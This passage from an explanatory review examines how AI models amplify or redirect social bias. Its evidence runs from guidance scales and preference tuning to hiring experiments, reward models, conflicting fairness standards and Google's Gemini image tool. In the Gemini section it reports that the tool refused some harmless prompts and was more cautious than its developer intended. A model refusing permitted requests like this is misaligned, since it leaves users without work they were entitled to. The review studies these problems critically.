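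Much of the apparent amplification therefore arises because the training captions are detailed, while users' prompts are short and leave gender open. The exact amount is uncertain. The 0.68 figure is a lower bound, because a caption that says "female mechanic" leaves the model little to amplify. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. With both restrictions in place, the remaining amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The explanation also doesn't change the result for a user who asks for engineers and gets men nine times out of ten.

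In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) also point out that some claims of amplification are based on comparing a model's pictures with workforce statistics. This comparison can't show whether the model exaggerated the bias in its training data or copied it.

### Image guidance

Caption mismatch can't explain a change that occurs while the prompt stays the same. Image generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. In theory this samples from

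$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w,$$

where $x$ is the picture, $y$ is the prompt and $w$ is the scale. A scale of 1 adds no exaggeration. Higher scales favour pictures that fit the prompt unusually well, which tend to be typical ones.

Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women when it has no prompt, and every picture of a man fits "engineer" 7/3 times as well as every picture of a woman. Men will then be 70% of the engineers it draws at a guidance scale of 1, 93% at 3, and more than 99% at 7. In practice, pictures within each group vary in how well they fit the word, and generators only approximate the formula, so the share of men rises less than this.

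Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect of the guidance scale for 33 occupations in three generators. In FLUX.2, whose default scale is 4, the share of women shown in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points as the scale went from 1 to 5.

The drift also tended to favour men. Among occupations with a male majority in the US workforce, stronger guidance in FLUX.2 increased that majority in 96.2% of the combinations of occupation and prompt. Among occupations with a female majority, it increased the majority in only 39.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's prediction without a prompt, which leans towards women. Guidance left the share of women in an occupation's pictures unchanged when it was about 63%, and reduced it when it was lower. By the formula, a guidance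 scale of 4 would reduce a share of 55% to about 31%. When Kim and colleagues shifted the prediction without a prompt towards men, the share that guidance left unchanged moved to 50% and the difference between the two kinds of occupation shrank, which is good evidence for their explanation.

Roos and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and found that changing the sampling settings, which developers usually choose for quality and speed, could reduce or amplify bias. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a correction that works at one guidance scale may not work at another.

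### Limited capacity

The earlier dialect calculation showed that a model with limited capacity can fit rare kinds of text poorly with little effect on its overall performance. The survey *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) also notes that models typically fit frequent features better.

In the extreme case, a model can't tell two kinds of text apart and has to make the same prediction for both. Suppose the correct probability of some word is 80% in standard English, which makes up 95% of a corpus, and 20% in a dialect that makes up the rest. The shared prediction with the lowest penalty is the average,

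$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77.$$

This is 3 points off for standard English and 57 points off for the dialect, even though the corpus represents both accurately. Hooker's two examples probably work in a similar way. Stopping training early leaves rare patterns only partly learned, and differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one example, which most affects patterns that appear in few examples.

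### Preference for typical answers

Preference tuning can have the same effect as a low temperature. People who compare answers tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites this finding and adds that collecting more preference data doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect estimate of what people prefer would include their preference for familiar answers.

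In the usual method, training maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best solution gives an answer $a$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. If raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_0(a)$ for familiar answers, the solution becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. A 70/30 split between two equally good answers then becomes 84/16, as it would at a temperature of 0.5, except that the change is now part of the model.

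There is good evidence that preference tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set, a model's answers to the same question all had the same meaning. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is less clear. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites research in which it also reduced variety, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that models could end up too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

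Less variety isn't necessarily unfair to any group. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that the dominant patterns in training data often match social biases, in which case concentrating on them would strengthen stereotypes. But women appeared more often in the output of the two post-trained versions of OLMo than in the corpus, so post-training doesn't always strengthen the majority pattern from pre-training.

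Someone who blames the data could also count this mechanism as a data problem, since preferences are data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the loss of variety "a data-level phenomenon, not purely algorithmic". Some repetition comes even more directly from the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pairing in AI-written stories, of the name Elias with a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data.

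### Training on other models' outputs

Bias amplification can compound when one model's outputs become another's training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists bias amplification among the risks of synthetic data, which is data produced by a model. Olmo 3 already learned from such data, and Kim and colleagues note that developers use guidance when generating synthetic pictures. Developers can also use synthetic data to reduce a skew, if they control what goes into it.

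Suppose a model learns the 70/30 split between "he" and "she" from human text and writes a new corpus at a temperature of 0.5. A second model learns from that corpus and writes the next one, and so on. The table shows the share of "he" in each corpus, first when all the text is synthetic and then when half of it is fresh human text:

| Corpus | All synthetic | Half human text |
|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 70% | 70% |
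| First round | 84% | 77% |
| Second round | 97% | 81% |
| Third round | 99.9% | 82% |

If half the training text is human-written, the share levels off at about 83%, so a steady supply of human-written text limits the damage. At a temperature of 1, the average share wouldn't change, but rare groups could still disappear by chance. A group with a true share of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, and a model trained only on those samples could not recover it.

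### Stereotypes about invented groups

A hiring game shows that models can also produce unfairness without any existing skew between the groups. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, a study from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to fill 40 jobs in an imaginary city. For each job, the model chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and knew nothing else about them. After each choice, it learned whether the hire had succeeded and earned a point if so. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

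Wu and colleagues scored how far the groups ended up in different kinds of work. Fair random assignment scores 0.25, people who had played the same game scored 0.84, and leading models averaged 1.39. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the team tested 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most. Newer and larger models tended to separate them more than older and smaller ones did, although the newer and larger models do better on bias benchmarks such as BBQ.

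The cause appears to be too little exploration. If the first doctor is a Tufa, the hire will probably succeed. Since the groups are equally able, hiring another Tufa earns as many points on average as trying an Aima, so the feedback never corrects the habit. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, models tried other groups after repeated failures, and the scores fell. A bonus for hiring a variety of people reduced the separation far more than asking the models to be fair.

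The stereotypes weren't accurate either. In another version, the groups' chances of success differed, from 75% to 90% depending on the job. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still identified the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Doubling the number of rounds didn't improve this.

In real hiring, unlike in the game, employers know much more about applicants than their ethnic group, and extra information weakened the effect. In a version about placing refugees in cities, adding age and education lowered the scores by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered them by 0.42. Real employers also rarely learn right away whether a hire was good. A tool that scores each résumé without seeing earlier results couldn't develop a stereotype this way. The danger is greater for AI agents that keep records of their decisions and learn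 from them.

Which group benefits depends on early luck, so the effects might partly cancel out across employers who use separate systems, though not if they share a record of past hires. Training data may still have influenced the experiment's results. It presumably contained no prejudice against the Tufa, but models may have learned from human writing to judge a whole group by one member.

### Measured and derived mechanisms

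Of these mechanisms, researchers have measured image guidance most clearly in recent models, because they can change the scale and leave everything else fixed. The same is true of the sampling software for diffusion language models, although few people use these models. Temperature has measurable effects, but their direction varies between models. Researchers have measured the loss of variety after preference tuning, but have mostly inferred its effect on particular groups. Commercial models explored too little in the hiring game, but only under artificial conditions.

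The argument about limited capacity is based here on the training objective, and the figures for repeated training on synthetic data were calculated, not measured over successive generations of a real model.

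## The view that post-training sets the direction of unfairness

According to a third view, unfair decisions depend mostly on developers' choices after pre-training. On this view, a model learns its associations with each group from the general corpus, and post-training determines which groups gain or lose from them.

Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, but it doesn't have to teach the model anything new about a group. It only has to change which of the answers the model could already give becomes the likely one. Example answers do this directly. In preference tuning, small differences in reward can have large effects. By the formula in the previous section, rewards of $r_A$ and $r_B$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ change the odds of answer A over answer B to

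$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and A's reward is 0.1 higher, an even split becomes 73% to 27%. Some developers also write principles, such as a rule against stereotyping, and have a model judge answers by them, so one sentence can influence many thousands of comparisons.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how far a small corpus can move a model. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and paraphrased some of them into fewer than 5,000 training questions. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the corpus from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. Among Llama 3.1 8B's answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the corpus. The party with more of the training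 examples also got more than its share of the models' answers. Ordinary post-training contains a much smaller proportion of political opinions, but this exaggeration persisted when they diluted the corpus with general tasks.

### Hiring before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 language models choose between pairs of applicants with different qualifications in 177 US occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices. The résumés stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status, and a regression separated the effects of these statements from those of the qualifications. All 20 post-trained models favoured women over otherwise identical men, and all but two favoured Black over White applicants. Disabled applicants did worse on average, although some models favoured them.

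Ten of the post-trained models have a public base version. The table shows how much more or less often models and human employers chose each group than an equally qualified comparison group. The model figures are calculated from the changes that Wang and colleagues report for these ten pairs, and the employer figures come from a meta-analysis of 169 experiments.

| Group | Base models | Post-trained models | Human employers |
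|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black applicants | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled applicants | −3% | −8% | −41% |

In a choice between two equal applicants, an advantage of 13% means the woman is chosen about 53 times in 100. The human figures are only roughly comparable, because employers in such experiments decide whether to respond to an application, while the models had to pick one of two applicants.

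Wang and colleagues describe the changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. The weights on education, experience and skills also rose, by 235% to 352%. Post-training made the models' nearly random choices consistent, which makes any existing preference more visible. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank. All three effects already had the same direction in the base models. In this study, post-training therefore did more to set the size of the unfairness than its direction, though disabled applicants still face a larger penalty than they did before post-training.

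To find out why disability fared worse, Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, not far below gender (5.8%) and race (5.1%). But examples that argued for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern. Race also had more such examples than gender, even though women gained more than Black applicants across the models. And a shortage of such examples would explain a smaller advantage for disabled applicants better than a growing penalty against them.

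They then looked inside the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Starting with two White, non-disabled men, they changed one label on the first man's résumé and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing him. Post-training made almost no difference to this effect in the early layers. By the last layer, it had raised the effect by 0.440 for race and 0.267 for gender, and lowered it by 0.083 for disability. Close to the output, this measure is almost the same as the decision, so it shows where in the network the change becomes visible but doesn't explain why post-training caused it.

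### Whom the model imagines

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its base version through three stages of post-training. The four versions wrote 19,200 narratives about workers in 15 occupations. Half came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that left the model to choose it.

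When the model chose the worker's gender, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For an occupation where the base model made the worker a woman half the time, that share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76%. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, the base model already produced a higher share of women than US labour statistics show. Post-training raised the share further, but differences between occupations remained. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds of a woman across all versions were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

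In the fine-tuning corpus, female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern accounts for the shift toward women. Some of the first jump may come from a difference in prompts. The base model can't reliably follow instructions, so it received the opening of a first-person description to continue, while the later versions received a request for a story. Among the three later versions, which shared the same prompts, the odds rose by a further 36%, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain some of the rise.

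Counting words could also miss preferences passed on from other models, which wrote much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues found that a model's answers can transmit its preferences even when the answers are about something else. They trained pairs of models to favour opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and had them answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Smaller models trained only on those answers acquired some of the original models' political leanings. A tendency to imagine women might spread in the same way, though for Olmo 3 this is only a conjecture.

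When prompts stated a gender, post-training also made stories about men more varied in content at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations compared with the base model. Stories about women gained only 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning, and showed no significant gain over the base model after the two later stages. Gadhia and colleagues thus found that the model wrote about women more often, but that its stories about them were less varied than its stories about men.

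### Older applicants and repeated rejection

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different developer. Names signaled an applicant's race and gender, and graduation years signaled whether the applicant was under 35 or over 45. Each version made 121,600 choices, each between two applicants.

On average, post-training raised the selection rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 points for women, and lowered it by 3.6 points for older applicants. The result for race depends on two models. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training nearly removed Gemma's penalty and turned Granite's into an advantage of 1.0 point. Without these two models, the average shift for Black applicants is about zero. Nemotron Nano 3 alone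 accounts for about half of the shift for women.

The age penalty is more consistent, and it grew in eight of the ten models. Five of the base models had no significant age effect, while all ten post-trained models had a significant penalty. In Granite 4, the effect went from zero to −10 points. This is better evidence than the other two studies provide that post-training can create a disadvantage rather than only enlarge one. But the profiles in this experiment listed a current job title and a graduation year without a full career history. An older applicant with the same title as a younger one has taken longer to reach it, and a model might treat that as a sign of weaker ability. That would still be age discrimination, but a fuller résumé might reduce it.

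Bone and colleagues also tested Olmo's separate stages. The table gives the effect of each signal on the selection rate, in percentage points:

| Signal | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Woman's name | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Older applicant | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

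The age penalty doubled during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed roughly the same. The advantage for Black names disappeared during fine-tuning, and the advantage for women hardly changed. The last two results are hard to reconcile with the general pattern in Wang and colleagues' study, where post-training increased both advantages. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues stated each applicant's race, whereas a name only suggests it, and safety training may make models react more to explicit statements. The hiring decisions also showed no shift like the increase in female characters in Olmo 3's stories, although the stories came from a smaller version of the model.

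If many employers use similar models, they may all reject the same person. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded when at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model independently had a 50% chance of doing so, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from greater agreement on qualifications, which employers presumably want. But the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

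These rates depend heavily on the study's design. Every model compared the applicant with the same rival, whereas real employers have different pools of applicants. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate applicants one at a time, the exclusion rate was under 1% for the base models and around 50% for the post-trained ones.

### Reward models and the people who rate answers

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning depend on judgements of which answers are better, and these judgements can favour some groups. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found racial and gender biases in reward models trained on various public preference datasets. Small changes to the beginning of a request changed which answers the models scored higher.

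*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, shows how such a bias can reach the finished assistant. Demir, Shen and colleagues gave a reward model the same answer twice, changing only the race or gender mentioned in the request. The answer scored 0.243 higher on average when the request mentioned a White person instead of a Black person, and 0.236 higher when it mentioned a man instead of a woman.

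Surprisingly, this constant preference does no harm in the training method they used, group relative policy optimisation. For each request, the method samples several answers and compares their rewards only with one another, so adding 0.24 to all of them changes nothing. The harm comes from a smaller effect. Answers that the model had written for a man scored 0.379 higher with the man's request than with the woman's, while answers it had written for a woman scored only 0.088 higher with the man's request. Half the difference between these figures,

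$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.379 - 0.088) \approx 0.15,$$

is a bonus for matching the answer to the gender in the request. This bonus varies between answers to the same request, so it doesn't cancel, and training reinforces the answers that earn it.

Demir and colleagues then trained a small model that initially treated the groups almost alike. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but also widened the demographic gaps in a set of yes-or-no decisions. In longer answers, its advice and tone varied more between groups, and it added more unprompted comments about race or gender. The training used requests for which race and gender should have made no difference. The experiment used one 4-billion-parameter model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems.

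Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and it can inherit bias from that model as well as from the people who rated the answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on identical preference data, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma. When scoring answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 preference pairs. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs brought the Llama and Gemma versions close together, but both still differed from a third family, Qwen. These are differences in values, not in the treatment of groups, but they show that pre-training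 can affect the reward model as well as the model whose answers it scores.

Human ratings are also less reliable than they seem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two preference datasets and found that raters' inconsistency skewed in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that shared working conditions could distort many raters' judgements in the same way. If so, hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't solve the problem.

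### Why stereotype scores can stay flat

The main objection to this view is that post-training barely changes a model's stereotypes, so it is unlikely to determine who benefits from them. Yahia and colleagues tracked stereotype scores across checkpoints and found that post-training barely changed them. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also supports the objection. It locates the units inside Olmo 3 7B that contribute to biased answers and finds that their distribution across layers changed only slightly over eight post-training checkpoints.

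Insensitive scores may be part of the answer. *Lost in Translation* (2026) began each test item with a sentence stating that common stereotypes about social groups are true. In English, scores rose by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearly flat score is therefore weak evidence that nothing else about the model has changed. The tests still have some value, because the rise occurred in all ten models, and a model may ignore an introductory sentence but still respond to training.

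A better explanation is that the stored associations persist while the behaviour built on them changes. In a simplified model of a hiring decision,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose})}{P(\text{reject})} = a\,q + b\,g,$$

where $q$ is the applicant's advantage in qualifications, $g$ is the strength of the association that the applicant's group evokes, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the model gives them. Post-training can change $b$ without touching $g$. If $g$ is 1 and $b$ goes from −0.2 to +0.1, an applicant with the same qualifications as the rival goes from a 45% chance of winning to 52%. A test that measures only $g$ would find no change.

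Several results fit this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, political leanings moved almost from one extreme to the other, but scores on three social-bias benchmarks didn't consistently change with them. Olmo 3's outputs included more women after post-training, and its ranking of occupations by gender stayed the same. The Chilean surname study found strong associations between surnames and elite schools in models that gave elite applicants no consistent advantage.

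But the explanation doesn't predict which way $b$ will move. It doesn't explain why post-training should help women and hurt older applicants, why the advantage for Black names should vanish in Olmo, or why some base models already lean towards women. Assistant-style text in mid-training may partly explain that lean in Olmo 3. To settle the matter, researchers would need to post-train the same base model several times, leaving out a different kind of example each time, and run the same hiring test on every version.

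### Whether preference data are just more training data

Someone who blames the training data could accept nearly all of this evidence, because example answers and preference pairs are training data too. They can also have the same two faults as a general corpus. Raters' choices contain data bias if the raters are typical of the model's users but share a prejudice, and data deviation if the raters differ from the users.

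There are signs of both data bias and deviation. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, finds gender and ethnicity biases in human preference datasets and examines how they pass into reward models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds that the scores of image reward models depend on the race and gender of the people shown, in a pattern that mirrors real-world demographics. A reward model that scores a picture of a male engineer higher because most engineers are men has a data bias, even if it reflects the workforce accurately. As for deviation, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's raters were largely White crowd workers, who can't represent the users of a worldwide product. This alone doesn't show that they rated answers differently than other people would have.

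If preferences count as data, the remaining dispute is over which data matter most and who is responsible for them. Developers collect most pre-training data from what other people have already written, but they commission post-training data or generate them with another model, so post-training data are much cheaper to replace.

Some of post-training's influence comes from choices other than the data, such as the order of the training stages. With the same mixtures of opinions, Liu and colleagues got the least exaggeration when preference tuning came before reinforcement learning, and much more when they reversed the order. Written principles don't fit the data view either, because a principle that a model should support disadvantaged groups isn't a biased or unrepresentative record of anything. If the model then favours those groups, it may be doing what its developer intended.

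## The view that no single standard of fair output exists

A model that favours women or Black applicants may be unfair, or it may be offsetting unfairness elsewhere. Nobody can say which without deciding how the model ought to treat them. According to a fourth view, nearly every claim about bias has this problem, because data and models are biased only relative to a fairness standard, and reasonable standards conflict on whether the same output is fair.

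### Four standards for a picture of a nurse

Suppose people ask an image generator for "a picture of a nurse" a hundred times. It draws 80 women and 20 men, and 70 of the hundred nurses are White. The table compares this result with four standards, using invented figures:

| Standard | Women | White people | Error for women | Error for White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's nursing workforce | 90% | 60% | 10 points too few | 10 points too many |
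| Population of the user's city | 51% | 30% | 29 points too many | 40 points too many |
| Parity between two genders and four racial groups | 50% | 25% | 30 points too many | 45 points too many |
| Stated context: a leaflet to recruit men in Lagos | 0% | About 0% | 80 points too many | About 70 points too many |

The same hundred pictures show too few women by one standard and too many by the other three.

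A survey can settle what the workforce standard requires, once people agree on a country. But anyone who thinks that unfair barriers keep men out of nursing will object to a generator that reproduces the resulting imbalance. Matching the local population lets users see people like their neighbours, but the software has to know where the users live.

Even parity, which sounds like the simplest standard, depends on how people are grouped. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes an image generator built into ChatGPT, uses seven racial categories, three of them Asian. If each category had an equal share of the people in the images, 43% of them would be Asian. Merging the three Asian categories into one would reduce that to 20%.

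The context a user gives is the hardest standard to object to, but many prompts include none. Researchers haven't settled which standard to use in those cases. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) calls it an open question whether search results for "CEO" should show the genders equally or match the gender mix of chief executives where the user lives.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

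With pictures, a developer can at least pick one standard and aim for it. Decisions about people raise a further problem, because criteria that all sound fair can contradict one another. Suppose a model shortlists applicants from two groups of 100. In group A, 50 applicants could do the job, and in group B, 20 could. In both groups, the model shortlists 80% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others:

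| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants shortlisted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Other applicants shortlisted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Capable share of the shortlist | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalized odds because it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and predictive parity, which requires the same share of shortlisted applicants to be capable in each group. An employer who noticed the last row would have a reason to trust shortlisted applicants from group B less.

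The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity follows from simple arithmetic. If a share $b$ of a group is capable, and the model shortlists a share $t$ of the capable applicants and $f$ of the others, the capable share of the shortlist is

$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for two groups but $b$ differs, the results can match only if the model never shortlists an incapable applicant (or never shortlists a capable one). To raise group B's figure to 80% without rejecting any additional capable applicants, the model would have to shortlist only 4 of the group's 80 incapable applicants. An incapable applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. A perfect model would avoid this conflict, but it would shortlist 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so it would still fail demographic parity.

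The philosophical article *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* explains that these results have divided opinion on whether fair prediction is feasible. One response is to satisfy the criteria approximately, and *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* offers a method for coming as close as possible to all three. *The Possibility of Fairness*, by Bell, Bynum and colleagues, shows that many models can have nearly equal error rates and predictive parity if people accept a small margin of error, even when the groups differ moderately. In the example, if 45 people in group B were capable instead of 20, 77% of its shortlist would be capable, three points below group A's share.

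The numbers of capable applicants can also be disputed. Group B's figure of 20 might reflect worse schooling, or prejudiced ratings of who is capable. A correspondence test avoids the conflict because the matched applicants have the same qualifications by design, so a model that ignores their names satisfies all three criteria. The sceptical view is therefore much weaker for matched résumés than for pictures of nurses.

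### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a general-purpose language model can't meet even one demanding fairness criterion, because it is used across many tasks and populations.

Nobody can remove gender or nationality from ordinary text the way a bank can delete the gender column from its loan records. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose trip to South America was easy because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" also removes the hint that she visited Brazil. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from the text.

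What counts as fair also depends on how a model is used. Gender should not affect a loan decision but may be essential to medical advice, so removing information about gender to make lending fairer could make the medical advice worse. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can perform fairly on every population. Just checking a model for fairness across 20 uses and 50 countries, for 10 characteristics and every pair of them, would take 55,000 tests.

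Combining fair models doesn't guarantee a fair system. Suppose an employer screens applicants with two models in turn, and each accepts half of the men and half of the women. If both models accept the same women but choose independently among the men, half of the women but only a quarter of the men will pass both.

Some older fairness criteria may no longer apply. A search engine can share exposure fairly among websites about roasting coffee, but if a chatbot uses those websites to answer a question about roasting without sending anyone to them, there is no exposure to share.

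Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the criteria. They give a convincing reason why nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair everywhere, but they do not show that a model can't be fair enough for a particular job. The point about conflicting uses also seems weaker than it first appears, because a language model's output depends on the request. The model could use gender in answering a medical question and ignore it in assessing a loan application without any change to its parameters. Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to apply the right kind of fairness in each context, though they warn that this could compound a model's blind spots.

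The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records that some experts think complete fairness is impossible, while others think near-complete fairness is achievable in practice. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, accept that fairness depends on context and conclude that regulators should require information instead of particular outcomes. They point out that a model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

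Raman and colleagues propose that developers disclose which companies use their models, and that those companies report who their users are and test the system in actual use. Although Raman and colleagues reject a universal standard, they still expect developers to fix data that would fail any reasonable standard, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

### Gemini's images of people

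In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a tool for generating images of people. The tool drew a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and according to MobileSyrup (2024), it also added people who weren't White to pictures of the Founding Fathers of the United States. Google withdrew the tool about three weeks later.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

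The training data can't plausibly explain the pictures of soldiers, because photographs of the German army in the 1940s would have pushed them the other way. Google's correction deliberately departed from the data, and such corrections can cancel data bias. This one may have worked reasonably well for football players, but with the soldiers it overrode the context the user had stated. Anthis and colleagues add that outsiders couldn't tell how the tool had turned a written request into a picture, which made the case harder to judge.

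Tests that reward a model for treating all groups alike would not catch this kind of error. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were of this type. More than half also left it unclear whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. The researchers therefore wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which have a right answer that distinguishes between groups. One asks which applicants a synagogue may favour when it hires an executive director. A model that always answers that groups are the same scores zero on that half, while guessing scores a third. The researchers tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

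Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers who used English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and adversarial testing. The company said it designed the tool to keep users in control of the creative process, though it ruled out some images, such as those of minors and photorealistic ones of identifiable people. It didn't say what mix of people the tool should show when a prompt doesn't specify one.

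OpenAI published more detail in March 2025. It compared its new generator with the older DALL·E 3 on prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and separately on prompts where history or the wording settles who should appear:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| One-person prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
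| Correct groups where the prompt settles them | 92% | 97% |

The new generator showed a wider range of people and made fewer errors of the Gemini kind, which suggests that a developer doesn't have to choose between the two goals. But the 21% average for women must have varied widely between prompts. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman on each try, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders in 20 tries. Only 46% did, so the generator must have drawn some kinds of people almost always as men and others almost always as women.

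OpenAI wrote that its figures don't imply a single "correct" balance, and that it eventually wants vague prompts to produce results suited to the user's location. Yet it planned to raise a score that is highest when all groups appear equally often. It didn't expect to reach that maximum, but it still counted changes toward equal representation as progress.

More recent documents contain less information. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) give results for violent, sexual and hateful images, but not for the gender or race of the people the models draw by default.

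### How the prompt changes the verdict

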